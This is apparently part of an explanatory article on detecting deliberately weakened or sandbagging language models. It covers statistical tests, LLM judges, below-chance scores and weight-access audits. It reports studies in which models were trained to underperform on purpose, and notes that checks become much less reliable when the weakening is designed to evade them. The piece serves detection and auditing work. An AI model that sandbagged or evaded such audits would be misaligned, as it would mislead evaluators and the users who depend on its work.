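Raising the temperature has little effect where the model is confident. A five-point lead in logits gives the preferred letter odds of about 148 to 1 at the normal setting and still about 12 to 1 at a temperature of 2, the highest the researchers tried. Higher temperatures lowered accuracy by at most 13.4 points. Adding random noise to the weights changed accuracy by less than a point until the model suddenly collapsed.

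A provider therefore could not reliably get a small, unnoticeable loss by asking the model to be slightly worse. An adapter is more precise, but an average miss of 1.9 points matters when the intended loss is only three. The setting also has to suit the task. When the researchers applied one setting from the reasoning questions to two public benchmarks, both scores were above the target, by an average of 14.2 points. With a Llama model, the lightest setting they tried cut accuracy on tool use from 60.5% to 11.6%. A provider could probably control the loss better on one narrow subject with its own graded questions than across everything a model does. A provider who only wants somewhat worse answers doesn't need an exact score.

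These results come from open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each version only once. The checks need graded questions or access to the model's internal scores, and they become much less reliable when someone designs the weakening with the checks in mind.

### One mediocre answer

Suppose a developer asks for a function that merges overlapping calendar bookings, and the code works on simple cases but fails when two bookings start at the same time. This code has no letter to count, and the throttling study has no clean curve for programming, partly because many of the longer answers hit the length limit.

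A single failure is very weak evidence that a model has been weakened. Suppose the full model fails on 20% of requests and a weakened one on 40%. One failure then doubles the odds that the model is weakened, which raises a 1% probability to about 2%. Five failures in a row on unrelated tasks would raise it to about 24%, if the developer could rule out server faults and other causes.

Repeating the request is a sensible first step, because a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web development tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at a temperature of zero. In *AgentLens* (2026), over five identical runs of a coding agent, 15 of 32 test points passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 varied.

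Asking another model to judge the answers may not help either. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, asked GPT-5-nano to flag answers that seemed to come from an altered system. It flagged 54.0% of the unaltered system's answers and 52.6% of those from a system with a changed prompt. The alterations were meant to keep the tested answers correct, so there was little for the judge to detect. A real loss of quality might be easier to detect.

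Su and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any judge. If an alteration changes the distribution of answers by an average of ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, then after N answers a test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most N × ε. For example, if a safeguard affects 10% of an engineer's requests, ε is at most 0.1, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has at most a 15% chance of detecting the safeguard from one randomly chosen answer.

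The developer could ask the model whether it is holding back, but the reply would be weak evidence. In *Did you lie?* (2026), two ordinary Llama models with no known sandbagging wrongly said yes to questions about sandbagging, the larger model to three of 11 and the smaller to six. An admission in the model's reasoning is more informative but still not conclusive. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote about sandbagging but then produced correct code.

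### A hundred graded answers

With a hundred graded answers and earlier results on the same tasks, the developer can look for a decline task by task, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues recommend in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026). If the results differ on a share p of N tasks, and accuracy has fallen by δ, the chance of detecting the fall is about

1 − Φ(1.645 − δ × √(N/p)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%. With 100 tasks and p = 15%, the developer would detect a two-point loss 13% of the time, a five-point loss 36% of the time and a ten-point loss 83% of the time.

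Detecting small losses takes far more data. Kübler and colleagues used about 20,000 questions to flag a loss of 0.3 points, and the result was borderline because one of their three tests did not reach the 5% significance level. For coding agents, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs of a 500-task benchmark.

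A hundred answers can show that a model has become worse, but usually not why. On multiple-choice tests, the pattern of answers can partly explain the decline. For example, if a model chose its most common letter for 46 of 100 answers instead of the expected 27, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

A score well below chance can be even more informative. Someone who doesn't know the answers will still guess some of them correctly, so a score that low means the person is recognising the right answers and avoiding them. Neuropsychologists use such scores to identify patients faking an impairment, and Cacioli's *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows the idea. Claude Opus 5's 1.2% in the throttling study is about three correct answers out of 250. On a hundred questions like those, a score of 16 or lower would be suspicious at the 5% level.

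A score above chance doesn't rule out deliberate weakening, though. Small models that Cacioli told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. A safeguard meant to produce mediocre answers could also work without pushing the score below chance.

Coding tasks have no answer letters for a model to favour, but the developer could check whether the model fails easy tasks while still solving hard ones, and compare it with a naturally weaker model on the same tasks. If the gap on hard tasks were the same as for reasoning questions (41% against 15%), about 33 hard tasks would be enough to suggest a difference. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds for code, and a bug could also cause failures on easy tasks.

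### Access to the weights

An auditor with a model's weights can try to bring out abilities it isn't showing. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), at the UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations, tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, two of them to underperform on some tests, and another team had to find those two. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading answers, trying prompts and examining activations.

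The auditors classified only one model correctly. They judged only one model fit for release, which was a weakened one, and suspected all three normal models. One of the normal models was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so the auditors had expected it to be more capable than it was.

The auditors did better once they could train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the hidden ability on that test in both weakened models, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on one of them during the game. But the same training raised a normal model's score on graduate-level science questions by 10 points. For one weakened model, it added about 35 points on security tasks, although hiding the ability had lowered its score by only 13. A rise after training therefore proves that the model can do better, but not that anyone weakened it, or by how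 much. Taylor and colleagues add that developers can hide an ability by accident, for example through a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge.

An auditor may also be able to restore the ability without training the model. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) used a steering-vector method to find a direction that separated a model's honest activations from its sandbagging ones. Resetting the activations along that direction to their honest value at one layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96% of the lost accuracy. The reset failed at every layer in another kind of model, where the change was spread over many layers.

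The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers already knew how to make each one answer honestly. An auditor who only suspects that a model is holding back may have no honest answers to compare with the ones it gives.

If the provider weakens the model while it runs, the stored weights may be normal, so the auditor also has to switch off any added prompts, steering vectors and adapters one at a time. Suppose the model is asked to write a booking function, and its code passes the tests in 80 of 100 runs with an adapter off and 60 of 100 with it on, with nothing else changed. The adapter is almost certainly making the code worse, but the auditor would still have to find out whether the provider intended that.
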